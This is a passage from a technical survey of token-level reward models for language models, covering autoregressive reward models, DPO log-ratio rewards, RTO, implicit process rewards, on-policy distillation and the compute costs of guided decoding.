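The probability that the ideal ARM gives to a prefix is the total probability of all the responses that extend it, which is $e^{W(s)}$ divided by a constant for the prompt. Dividing the probability of the longer prefix by that of the shorter one gives the next-token probability, and the constant cancels:

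$$\log \pi_r(a \mid s) = W(s + a) - W(s).$$

The ideal reward for a token is thus the change it makes in the log of the sum of exponentiated rewards over all completions. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove the general result that rewards for whole sequences and next-token scores correspond exactly one-to-one. Computing the scores from the rewards means working backwards from the end of every possible text. The amount of computation grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length, and without a maximum length the sum might not be finite. An ARM never does this computation, but a perfectly trained one would output its result.

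$W$ counts every completion equally, however unlikely the base model is to write it. The soft value $V^*$ weights each completion by its probability under the base model. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) makes this weighting explicit in its derivation. In the earlier example, prefix A leads to endings worth +6 and −6, and prefix B leads to one worth +4. At a scale of 1, $W$ is 6.0 for A and 4.0 for B. If there are ten ways of wording B's ending, all worth +4, $W$ for B rises to 6.3, which ranks B above A. The soft value of B stays at 4, below A's 5.3, because splitting an ending into ten wordings doesn't change its total probability. Making A's good ending less likely under the base model lowers A's soft value but leaves its $W$ at 6.0.

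Equal counting also lets gibberish dominate the sum. Of the roughly $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, nearly all are gibberish. Even if $10^{100}$ of them were good, the gibberish would outweigh them unless the good ones had rewards higher by about 850 times $\beta_r$. A reward that stays between −10 and 10 allows a gap of at most 20, which is enough only if $\beta_r$ is below about 0.02. With a larger $\beta_r$, the exact ARM for such a reward would mostly measure how much gibberish can follow each token.

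A trained ARM avoids this because it starts as a language model that already gives gibberish an extremely low log-probability, and the preference pairs contain too little gibberish to change that. As a result, its reward also includes a strong preference for fluent, predictable text, which comes from pretraining rather than from anyone's judgement of the responses. Subtracting the base model's log-probability, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does, would remove much of this preference.

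### The reading as an advantage

Xu and colleagues interpret a token's log-probability as an advantage that accounts for the token's effect on all later steps. They rely on *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which assumes that people prefer the behaviour with less regret, meaning the one that loses less compared with acting optimally. The usual model assumes instead that people prefer the behaviour with the higher total reward. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a task that gives a reward only at the goal. Two attempts that fall short both receive zero reward, but most people would prefer the one that moved towards the goal.

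Under this assumption, preferences depend on the sum of the optimal advantages along each attempt. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the reward for keeping the policy's choices random. In this setting, an action's optimal advantage equals the weight on the bonus times the action's log-probability under the best policy. Training log-probabilities on preferences therefore fits the advantages directly. For text, this gives the ARM's loss, with $\beta_r$ as the weight.

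For complete responses to the same prompt, it doesn't matter which of the two assumptions is true, because the summed advantages differ from the reward only by the prompt's value, which cancels when the loss compares two responses. The derivation of $W$ also gives an advantage without any theory of regret, since $\beta_r\,(W(s + a) - W(s))$ is a value after the token minus a value before it.

An ARM's token rewards can't exceed zero, whereas the advantages in the earlier bleach example were positive for good tokens such as "No". They also reflect what would happen later under a policy optimized for both reward and randomness, with no penalty for moving away from a base model. Hejna and colleagues note that adding the log-probability under a reference model to the reward gives their objective the usual penalty, but the ARM's loss has no reference-model term.

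Hejna and colleagues also prove that the log-probabilities are the optimal advantages for some reward function, no matter how little preference data was used in training. Such a reward function exists for any language model, even one never trained on preference pairs, because the inverse formula of Blondel and colleagues produces one from the model's own token log-probabilities. The proof therefore rules out token rewards that contradict each other, but it doesn't make them match people's preferences any better.

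### What a finite set of pairs leaves open

The uniqueness theorem assumes that the reward of every response is known up to a constant, but a real dataset contains comparisons of only a tiny fraction of possible responses. Hejna and colleagues show that many different policies can then minimise the loss. Some of these policies give high probability to actions that never appear in the data.

If training lowers the bleach pair's two sums from −2.0 and −4.0 to −12.0 and −14.0, the margin and the loss stay the same. But both responses lose nearly all their probability, which must go to other responses that nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by multiplying the rejected response's sum by a number between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 0.5 and a scale of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 for the original sums and 2.58 for the lower ones, so training tends to keep both responses probable.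 They tested this on simulated robots, not text, and GenARM's loss doesn't include the multiplier.

The learned rewards may not carry over to unseen wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies the version of the reward that subtracts the log-probability under the starting model. This subtracted term is fixed for each response, so it doesn't change the direction in which a pair pushes the network. The paper's analysis assumes that only the output layer learns and the network's internal states stay fixed. For one-token responses, each training step then changes only the output weights for the two tokens in the pair, as at the fork in the bleach example. Learning that "No" beats "Yes" therefore doesn't help the model rank "Never" against "Sure", and the paper proves that accuracy on such unseen tokens stays at 50%. A whole-response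 reward model can rank them correctly because it scores the internal state after the word, which is probably similar for "No" and "Never".

With longer responses, the result can be worse than chance. After the responses diverge at "No" and "Yes", training raises the probability of "dangerous" in "No, that is dangerous", which lowers the probability of "hazardous", even though it would fit equally well. Training also lowers the probability of "fine" in "Yes, that is fine", which raises the probability of "safe". The good answer reworded as "No, that is hazardous" may therefore lose reward, while the bad answer reworded as "Yes, that is safe" may gain it.

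Razin and colleagues produced this effect with four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learnt to rank these responses perfectly. On reworded versions, the whole-response models still scored 100%, while the log-probability models scored about 2%. Eight responses are an extreme case, since a large dataset contains many wordings of the same idea. But when they trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, the log-probability versions still generally did worse than the whole-response versions on paraphrased and translated responses, though they did as well or better on mathematics and code.

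These models can recognise good responses without being able to write them, even though the reward is a probability of writing the response. Razin and colleagues trained one to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but never generated a correct one. This can happen because there are so many wrong answers. If one correct answer is ten times as probable as each of a million wrong ones, the model ranks it above every wrong answer but writes it only about once in 100,000 attempts.

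### Training cost and an example of scored tokens

Training an ARM takes about as long as training a whole-response reward model. Xu and colleagues trained one of each on a filtered version of HH-RLHF, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Both runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. One pass through the data took 12,162 seconds for the ARM, 3.8% longer than the 11,722 seconds for the whole-response model. The ARM has about 131 million more parameters, or 2%, because its final layer is larger. By the earlier estimate for an A100 GPU, labelling every token with eight rollouts would cover only about 60 responses of 500 tokens in the time the ARM took to train.

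To show what an ARM learns, Xu and colleagues trained one on the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. They then coloured each token by its reward in two responses to a prompt asking for an effective way to deal with people who disagree. The ARM gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" in the harmless response, and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel" in the harmful one, which recommended ignoring people's views and using cruel words.

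The example fits the theory, but it is only one pair of responses, and Xu and colleagues don't measure how often the token rewards agree with human judgement. Comparing rewards across positions can also mislead. A word that completes a fixed phrase has a log-probability near zero, so its reward looks high even if the word adds little to the response. A fairer test would compare "cruel" with "kind" after the same prefix, as guided decoding does.

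### The pull of response length

Every token adds a negative number to the sum, so longer responses tend to score lower. If the tokens average −1 before training, a 100-token response scores −100 and a 200-token response scores −200. At a scale of 0.05, the margin is 5, and the untrained ARM gives the shorter response a 99.3% probability of being preferred. If people preferred the longer one, training has to close this gap before the ARM can rank the pair correctly, for instance by raising the longer response's average to −0.5 or lowering the shorter one's to −2.

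*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) describes the average log-probability per token as often more suitable for comparing responses of different lengths. An ARM would lose its main advantage if it used this average, because each token's contribution would depend on the final length of the response, which isn't known during generation.

The pull doesn't necessarily make guided text shorter, because guided decoding compares candidates for the same position, and each adds one negative term. Length depends on how the ARM scores the end token compared with tokens that continue the response. In the exact solution, the end token's reward would include a correction for length. Suppose every response were equally good, the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens and the limit were 100 tokens. Ending at once would then need a reward of about −1,070, to match 99 ordinary tokens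 at −10.8 each. No fluent language model scores the end token anywhere near that low, so a trained ARM's behaviour at the end of a response depends on its starting model and on the lengths of the responses in its data.

### Several preferences in one model

People may want different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM trains one ARM per preference and adds their log-probabilities, weighted by the user's choice. With three preferences, it runs three reward models for every token. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out that separately trained ARMs may also conflict when combined. They train a single ARM whose parameters depend on a vector $\alpha$, which lists each preference's share and sums to 1.

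They do this by inserting a small matrix into the LoRA correction:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\, B\, W(\alpha)\, A,$$

where $\theta_0$ is a frozen weight matrix, $B$ and $A$ are the thin matrices and $s$ is a fixed scale. In their experiments $W$ is an 8 × 8 matrix. One 4 × 4 block is the same for all users, and a linear layer computes another from $\alpha$. For three preferences, this reduces the number of trained parameters from 4.59 million to 1.53 million when the ARM is built on a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

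Lin and colleagues argue that $BWA$ is more expressive than the usual $BA$ because, with $B$ and $A$ fixed, it can reach $r^2$ independent directions instead of $r$, where $r$ is the width of the thin matrices. For any single $\alpha$, ordinary LoRA could produce the same correction by merging $W$ into $B$, so the benefit is that many settings of $\alpha$ can share one $B$ and one $A$.

Each training step draws a random $\alpha$, computes the ARM loss on a batch for each preference, and adds up the losses using $\alpha$ as the weights. Suppose one response is more helpful than another by 1 point, but more harmful by 6 points. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness, the weighted reward is higher for the less harmful response by 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1. The labels, however, record only which response is better on each preference, not by how much. If they always match the scores, PARM's loss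 for this pair is lowest when the ARM gives the more harmful response a 70% probability of being preferred. The ARM can learn how severe the harm is only by generalising from other pairs.

In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) add a loss that addresses this, although they introduce it to reduce overfitting to single preferences. They score both responses with existing reward models, sum each response's scores weighted by $\alpha$, and use the totals to produce an overall label. In the example, this label favours the harmless response. With a weight of 0.5 on this loss, as in their safety experiments, the probability for the more harmful response that minimises the combined loss falls from 70% to 47%, which narrowly reverses the ranking.

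UniARM also replaces PARM's adapter. Xie and colleagues suspect that PARM's shared and preference-specific blocks get in each other's way, since both extract features from the text. In UniARM, one shared LoRA correction extracts the features $h'$, and the user's preferences only rescale and shift them:

$$\tilde{h} = (1 + \gamma) \odot h' + \eta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Small matrices compute $\gamma$ and $\eta$ from the averaged embeddings of written descriptions of the preferences, with $\alpha$ as the weights. Once a user has chosen $\alpha$, the software can fold the scaling and the shift into the model's weights, so generation takes no longer than with PARM. An ablation attributed most of the improvement over PARM to the new adapter and the rest to the additional loss.

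### Pairs without human labels, for images

*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the ARM to models that answer questions about images, which sometimes describe objects that aren't there. The loss is the same, with the image as an additional input. The main change is that the answering model produces the preference pairs itself. Its answer for the original image is the rejected response. To produce the preferred response, it answers the same question for several altered copies of the image and merges these answers. In one example, the merged caption includes a red traffic light and a billboard that the original caption missed.

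This makes data easy to produce, but nobody checks whether the merged answer is better. Merging can carry over mistakes as well as correct details, and it probably makes answers longer, so the ARM may learn to reward length and detail even when they don't improve the answer.

Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters in 0.4 hours and used it to guide models with 7 billion or more. Some of these larger models use a different tokeniser from the reward model. For those, the software converts the reward model's most probable tokens to text, splits that text with the larger model's tokeniser and carries the probabilities over. The match is approximate because a single token in one vocabulary can correspond to several in the other.

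## Can the probabilities of two language models supply the reward during training?

An autoregressive reward model scores a token by its log-probability under one model, and its training involves no base model. The log-ratio reward uses two models. It compares a tuned model, which developers have trained on preferences or correct answers, with the base model from which that training started:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

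A token earns a positive reward if tuning made it more probable and a negative one if tuning made it less probable.

### From the best policy to a token reward

The best policy near the base model multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

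The last term is the same for every response to the prompt. Each term in the sum is the soft value after the token minus the soft value before it, which follows from the earlier formula for the best policy's next-token probabilities. A tuned model equal to $\pi^*$ would therefore give exact soft advantages without rollouts.

For example, suppose the bleach question has only four possible answers of three tokens each, and beta is 1. The rewards are 2 for "No, toxic gas", 1 for "No, bad smell", 0 for "Yes, usually safe" and −1 for "Yes, perfectly safe". The base model starts with "No" 60% of the time and, after either first word, is equally likely to choose each of the two possible second words.

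| Token | Base model | Best policy | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 92% | +0.42 |
| toxic | 50% | 73% | +0.38 |
| gas | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Yes | 40% | 8% | −1.58 |
| perfectly | 50% | 27% | −0.62 |
| safe | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The token rewards of "No, toxic gas" add up to 0.80 and those of "Yes, perfectly safe" to −2.20. For all four answers, the sum is lower than the response's reward by the same constant, $\log Z(x) = 1.20$. The last word of each answer has a reward of zero because the words before it already determine it.

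Nobody has the best policy, so a trained model has to stand in for it. DPO, introduced in 2023, trains one by putting the log-ratio sums into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^l \mid x)}\right).$$

The unknown constant cancels in the difference. "Direct Preference Optimization" derived this for whole responses, and Rafailov and colleagues later derived it for tokens. They prove that for any token-level reward function, some log-ratio reward gives the same preferences and best policy. The individual token rewards may differ, because the log-ratio reward equals the original reward plus the change in soft value, a potential-based bonus. If a judge gave the whole reward at the last token, the log-ratio would shift it to the earlier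 tokens that made a good ending likely.

Scoring a finished response takes one forward pass of each model. For a 500-token response, the two models together process 1,000 tokens, whereas eight rollouts from every position would generate 998,000. Training runs that penalise distance from the base model already compute the base model's log-probabilities, so only the tuned model's pass is extra. The developer must still train the tuned model beforehand and keep it in memory.

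### Adding the log-ratio to PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use a DPO model's log-ratios as rewards for PPO. In their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), each token earns

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

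and the last token also earns the score of a whole-response reward model. Without that score, and with equal weights, the base model would cancel and the best policy would be the DPO model itself. To improve on DPO at the optimum, RTO therefore needs unequal weights or information from the whole-response score.

The table shows win rates, in percent, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback. The rates are adjusted for response length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard. In the last three rows, only the placement of RTO's DPO rewards changes.

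| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards paid at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, all rewards paid at the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO, DPO total subtracted at the last token | 27.52 | 19.2 |

In the last row, the DPO rewards add up to zero for every response, so they meet the condition for a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. Win rates were about the same as for full RTO, so the benefit comes mainly from how the rewards are distributed across tokens, not from the DPO model's total score for the response. A better whole-response reward model probably doesn't explain the benefit, because RTO used one with 1 billion parameters and PPO used one with 8 billion. However, SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reinforcement learning,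 scored 25.46% on AlpacaEval 2, close to RTO's result.

RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. Zhong and colleagues also explain in theory why such savings might be expected. They take a response's reward to be its log-probability under an ideal model. A learner that receives only total rewards must try every response to be sure of finding the best. With token rewards, it can rule out all responses that share a bad opening, because log-probabilities are never positive and later tokens therefore can't raise the total. In their example, with two possible tokens and responses of length three, this reduces the number of trials from eight to at most four. The proof assumes exact token rewards, which a DPO model doesn't provide.

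### Step rewards from final answers

Mathematical solutions can be labeled by whether the final answer is correct, and this label is easier to obtain than a preference. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains the tuned model on this label alone. Besides DPO, the paper tests a cross-entropy loss, which needs no pairs because it treats $\sigma(r)$ as the probability that a solution is correct. The reward for a step is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

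They prove that the running sum of log-ratios up to any token equals the soft value of that prefix:

$$\sum_{i \le t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\big], \qquad r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The exponential of $r(x,y)/\beta$ is a product of probability ratios, and the ratios up to token $t$ are fixed. Averaging the product of the remaining ratios over the base model's continuations gives 1, because multiplying each ratio by its base probability leaves the tuned model's probabilities, which sum to 1. At the start of the response no ratios are fixed yet, so $e^{r/\beta}$ must average 1 over the base model's responses. The cross-entropy version therefore can't give every solution to an easy problem a score above zero, even if all of them are correct.

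Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. From sets of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three models, the trained model then picked the one whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. Averaged over these settings, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 50.4% when the model was trained with DPO and 48.4% with cross-entropy. Their own version of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps with rollouts, reached 47.8% on the same data. Collecting its data and training it took 38.8 times as many arithmetic operations as for the cross-entropy version. Further training on the Math-Shepherd step labels did not help, though they caution that the labels were noisy and that they may not have used them in the best way.

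The tuned models were much worse than the original Llama model at solving problems themselves. The original solved 45.2% of the 500 problems, the DPO version 25.8% and the cross-entropy version 28.6%. This matters for reinforcement learning because each tuned model is the best policy for its own log-ratio reward at the same beta. A policy that perfectly optimised the DPO version's reward, with no other reward, would therefore solve 25.8% of the problems. The log-ratios can rank ordinary solutions well and still be a bad objective, which is a good reason to combine them with a reward for the final answer.

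### Updating the reward model during training

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, 2025) describes PRIME, which combines token rewards with the result of checking the final answer. The policy writes several responses to each problem, and a program checks their final answers. These results also train the model in the numerator of the log-ratio, so the reward model keeps learning from the policy's latest responses. If the policy finds a kind of wrong solution that scores well, the next round of training lowers the score of such solutions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the advantage is the final result plus the remaining token rewards, minus a baseline computed from the other responses to the same prompt.

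Reinforcement learning with PRIME improved a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average results on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1%. This gain includes whatever the final-answer reward would have achieved alone, so it doesn't measure the contribution of the token rewards. The final model outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with 10% of that model's training data.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that implicit rewards remove the need for step labels but not for correct final answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) reports that PRIME works only where outcomes are either right or wrong. Its own method, for agents that act in several steps, trains on pairs of attempts with a DPO-like loss. It uses the previous version of the policy in the denominator, so the reward measures improvement over the recent policy rather than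 over a distant starting point.

### A teacher's probabilities as the reward

The numerator can also come from a stronger model that already exists. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, traditionally by training on text that the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes the drawback: the student practises in contexts that the teacher often reaches, which may differ from those it reaches itself. On-policy distillation has the student write the response and the teacher score it. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual token reward,

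$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the teacher is the DPO model, this is RTO's reward with equal weights, up to a constant factor. If the student opens with "No" 60% of the time and the teacher does so 92% of the time, "No" gets a reward of +0.43 and "Yes" gets −1.61. The average over the student's own choices is −0.39. This average can never be positive, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's term as the actual reward and the student's term as a bonus for keeping its choices random.

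The usual update credits each token only with its own reward. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) shows that the exact gradient also includes the rewards of all later tokens, because an early token changes the context for what the student writes next. Leaving out the later rewards reduces noise, but it gives full credit to a token that the teacher could continue well, even if the student then continues it badly. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of research on the method's failures, calls this token-level estimate brittle on long outputs.

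A single token can also dominate an update. If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it one in a million, the reward is −11.5. *SAVOR* (2026) builds on a method that replaces the teacher with a mixture of teacher and student. With an equal mixture, no token's reward can fall below −0.69. Alternatively, training can compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which removes the noise from sampling one token. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes this as requiring a lot of computation and the single-token version as the most widely used.

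Several developers now train large models this way. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learnt from more than ten specialised teachers, and that distilling the smaller Qwen3 models took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. The comparison overstates the savings if it leaves out the GPU hours used to train the teacher.

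The reward measures how closely the student resembles the teacher, whether or not the resemblance improves the answer. In an experiment described in LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student trained without any task reward picked up its teacher's habit of shorter reasoning and kept its performance. The developers wanted that habit, but *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* warns that some of the largest differences between teacher and student may be stylistic. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a higher-scoring teacher isn't always enough, because the two models must have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher must offer abilities the student hasn't already met in training.

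### Showing the teacher the solution

On-policy self-distillation needs no stronger model. As *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) explains, one model plays both roles. The student sees only the problem, and the teacher also sees extra information $z$, typically a verified solution. At the start of training the two have the same weights, so the token rewards add up to

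$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, z)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(z \mid x, y)}{p(z \mid x)}.$$

The equality is Bayes' rule, and it holds if the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The total reward measures how much the student's response raises the probability of that solution. A correct step from a different method can receive a negative reward. If the student assigns such a step a probability of 30% and the teacher, given the solution, assigns it 3%, the reward is −2.3.

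*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether showing the teacher the solution helps the student. The teachers used a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, and the students did not. After 100 training steps, students whose teacher saw only the problem did better than those whose teacher also saw the solution, by 1.36 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 15.21 for one with 4 billion and 8.60 for one with 8 billion. Much of the benefit that developers might credit to the solution can therefore come from the teacher's thinking mode.

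Showing the teacher the solution can harm students that already use long reasoning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, cites a relative loss in accuracy of up to 17%. According to the review, information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) accordingly shows the teacher only the structure of the problem-solving, extracted from a verified solution. In-Context Value Learning avoids the problem by giving the extra information to the critic, so the policy never has to imitate a model with more information.

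### Dependence on the base model

The log-ratio can be small for a good token because the base model already favours it. If the base model opened with "No" 99% of the time, the reward for that word could be at most 0.01 at a beta of 1. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is useful in reinforcement learning, where the policy has little left to learn about such tokens, but unhelpful for choosing between finished responses. Accuracy did not fall when they removed the base model from the scoring, which left the same form of reward as in an ARM. The untuned Llama model's log-probabilities alone reached 45.8%, so part of the ranking ability predated tuning.

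The sign of a reward also doesn't separate good choices from bad ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that the log-ratio, averaged over the base model's own choices, is minus beta times a divergence and so can't be positive. In the bleach example, the average per response is −0.50, and "No, bad smell" has a total of −0.20 despite its reward of 1. When Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the model before DPO, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fell during training, although the gap between them grew. Rewards that are negative on average can favour short responses, because each extra token tends to lower the total. Zhong and colleagues included the whole-response score partly to prevent extreme lengths.

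### Unfamiliar wording

The rewards may also fail on text unlike the training data. Razin and colleagues found that they did so with paraphrases and translations, but not with mathematics and code. Most of the successful uses above are in mathematics, so the results may not carry over to other subjects. The scores did carry over to other models' solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained only on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, yet when their DPO version chose among 64 solutions, it raised the accuracy of a weaker Mistral model from 9.6% to 28.8% and that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 63.2% to 72.2%.

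The training method can limit the effect of the reward model's errors. PRIME keeps retraining its reward model on the policy's latest responses. In the version of RTO that subtracts the total DPO reward at the end of the response, the DPO model's errors can put credit on the wrong tokens but can't change the response's total reward.

### Do the token scores locate errors?

The theorem about running sums doesn't settle this, because its proof doesn't depend on training and would hold even for two models with random weights. It shows that the token scores are consistent with the total reward that the two models define, but they would be just as consistent with an inaccurate total.

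To test whether a DPO model's token rewards can locate errors, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The rewards changed at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. The researchers show only a few such examples and call for larger studies.

They also used the scores for search. Adding the base model's log-probabilities back to the log-ratios gives the tuned model's log-probabilities, so the best response under the standard objective is the tuned model's most probable one. On summaries, keeping five candidate texts at each step instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the responses became extremely long and the win rate fell, which suggests that a wider search found responses that scored well because of errors in the scores.

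The best evidence that the placement of rewards matters in training comes from RTO, where giving the same rewards at the last token lowered the Arena-Hard score from 20.3% to 13.1%. But spreading the reward across tokens in any reasonable way might help PPO somewhat. Shuffling the token rewards within each response, as in the DATC experiments, would separate the benefit of spreading the reward from the benefit of putting it on the right tokens.

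## How can one pass of a reward model score every candidate token?

During training, a log-ratio reward only has to score the tokens the policy wrote. Guided decoding also needs scores for tokens the model might write next. A reward model with a language model's output layer scores all these candidates in one pass, instead of taking each as a separate input. This greatly reduces the number of tokens processed, though not always the waiting time, and it limits which rewards the model can represent.

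### Where the candidate enters the network

A transformer summarises the text it has read in a vector, and the number of entries in that vector is the model's hidden width $d$. Write $h(s)$ for the vector after prefix $s$. A prefix scorer appends the candidate token $a$ to the text, runs all its layers and multiplies the result by a single learned vector $w$. A vocabulary scorer runs on the prefix alone and has a learned vector $u_a$ for every token:

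$$r_{\text{prefix}}(s + a) = w \cdot h(s + a), \qquad r_{\text{vocab}}(a \mid s) = u_a \cdot h(s).$$

*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) calls the two designs V-style and Q-style, after the value $V$ of a state and the value $Q$ of an action.

A vocabulary scorer uses the candidate token only in the last multiplication, which takes little computation. The output layer that scores all 32,000 tokens added about 2% to the parameters of Xu and colleagues' ARM, so scoring every token takes roughly 2% more arithmetic than scoring one.

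Two methods from 2021, GeDi and DExperts, used this design before GenARM. They scored the whole vocabulary with language models trained on text that had or lacked a desired attribute, such as politeness. GeDi's scorer processes one token per step, as does each of DExperts' two scorers.

### Counting the tokens

A prefix scorer that rates $k$ candidates at each of $m$ steps processes $k\,m(m+1)/2$ tokens if it rereads the whole response for every candidate. This number grows with the square of the response's length. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), reduced it to $km$ by using a causal transformer with a cache as the reward model, which then processes only the new token for each candidate. A vocabulary scorer with the same kind of cache processes $m$ tokens.

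| Tokens processed for a 500-token response | 10 candidates | 50,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix scorer, no cache | 1,252,500 | 6.3 billion |
| Prefix scorer with cache | 5,000 | 25 million |
| Vocabulary scorer with cache | 500 | 500 |

The cache doesn't help if earlier tokens can attend to later ones, because each new token then changes all the stored results. DeBERTa has this problem, and *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026) lists it as the basis of some PARGS reward models.

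Khanov and colleagues put the compute for ARGS at order $km^2$ even with caching. This is consistent with Deng and Raffel's estimate, because Khanov and colleagues count attention operations and Deng and Raffel count processed tokens. A new token at position 300 attends to about 300 earlier ones, so the number of attention operations grows with the square of the length even when the number of processed tokens doesn't. Ordinary decoding takes order $m^2$ attention operations, and by both papers' counts a prefix scorer multiplies the reward model's work by $k$.

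The saving from scoring every candidate in one pass depends on the size of the reward model relative to the base model. If the reward model has $N_r$ parameters and the base model has $N$, guided decoding with $k$ candidates takes roughly $1 + kN_r/N$ times as much arithmetic as ordinary decoding when it uses a prefix scorer, and $1 + N_r/N$ times as much when it uses a vocabulary scorer. With ten candidates and models of equal size, these factors are 11 and 2. If the reward model is instead a hundredth the size of the base model, they are 1.1 and 1.01. Deng and Raffel calculated that RAD, using GPT-2 Small as the reward model, multiplies the computation needed for decoding by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

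Scoring candidates also takes memory, and Deng and Raffel note that RAD's memory use grows in proportion to $k$ and that tracking and copying the cache slows decoding. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at 16-bit precision, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token. ARGS allowed prompts of 2,048 tokens and responses of 128, so the cache for a full-length text takes about 1.1 gigabytes. If the software keeps one copy per candidate, ten candidates need 11 gigabytes and forty need 46.

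Khanov and colleagues found that scoring 40 candidates instead of 10 made only a slight difference in ARGS, presumably because the base model's top ten nearly always include a good token. For decoding, then, the main benefit of a vocabulary scorer is that it scores those ten with less compute.

### How RAD trains its scorer

RAD learns from texts with numerical labels, not from preference pairs. For detoxification, Deng and Raffel used 2 million comments that people had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. For a text of $T$ tokens with label $c$, the loss compares the score of every prefix with the label of the whole text:

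$$L = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\big(r(y_{\le t}) - c\big)^2, \qquad S = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

The weight $t$ makes later prefixes count more. In a four-token text, the prefixes have weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. One pass over the text yields all the scores, so training on every prefix takes hardly more computation than training on only the last one.

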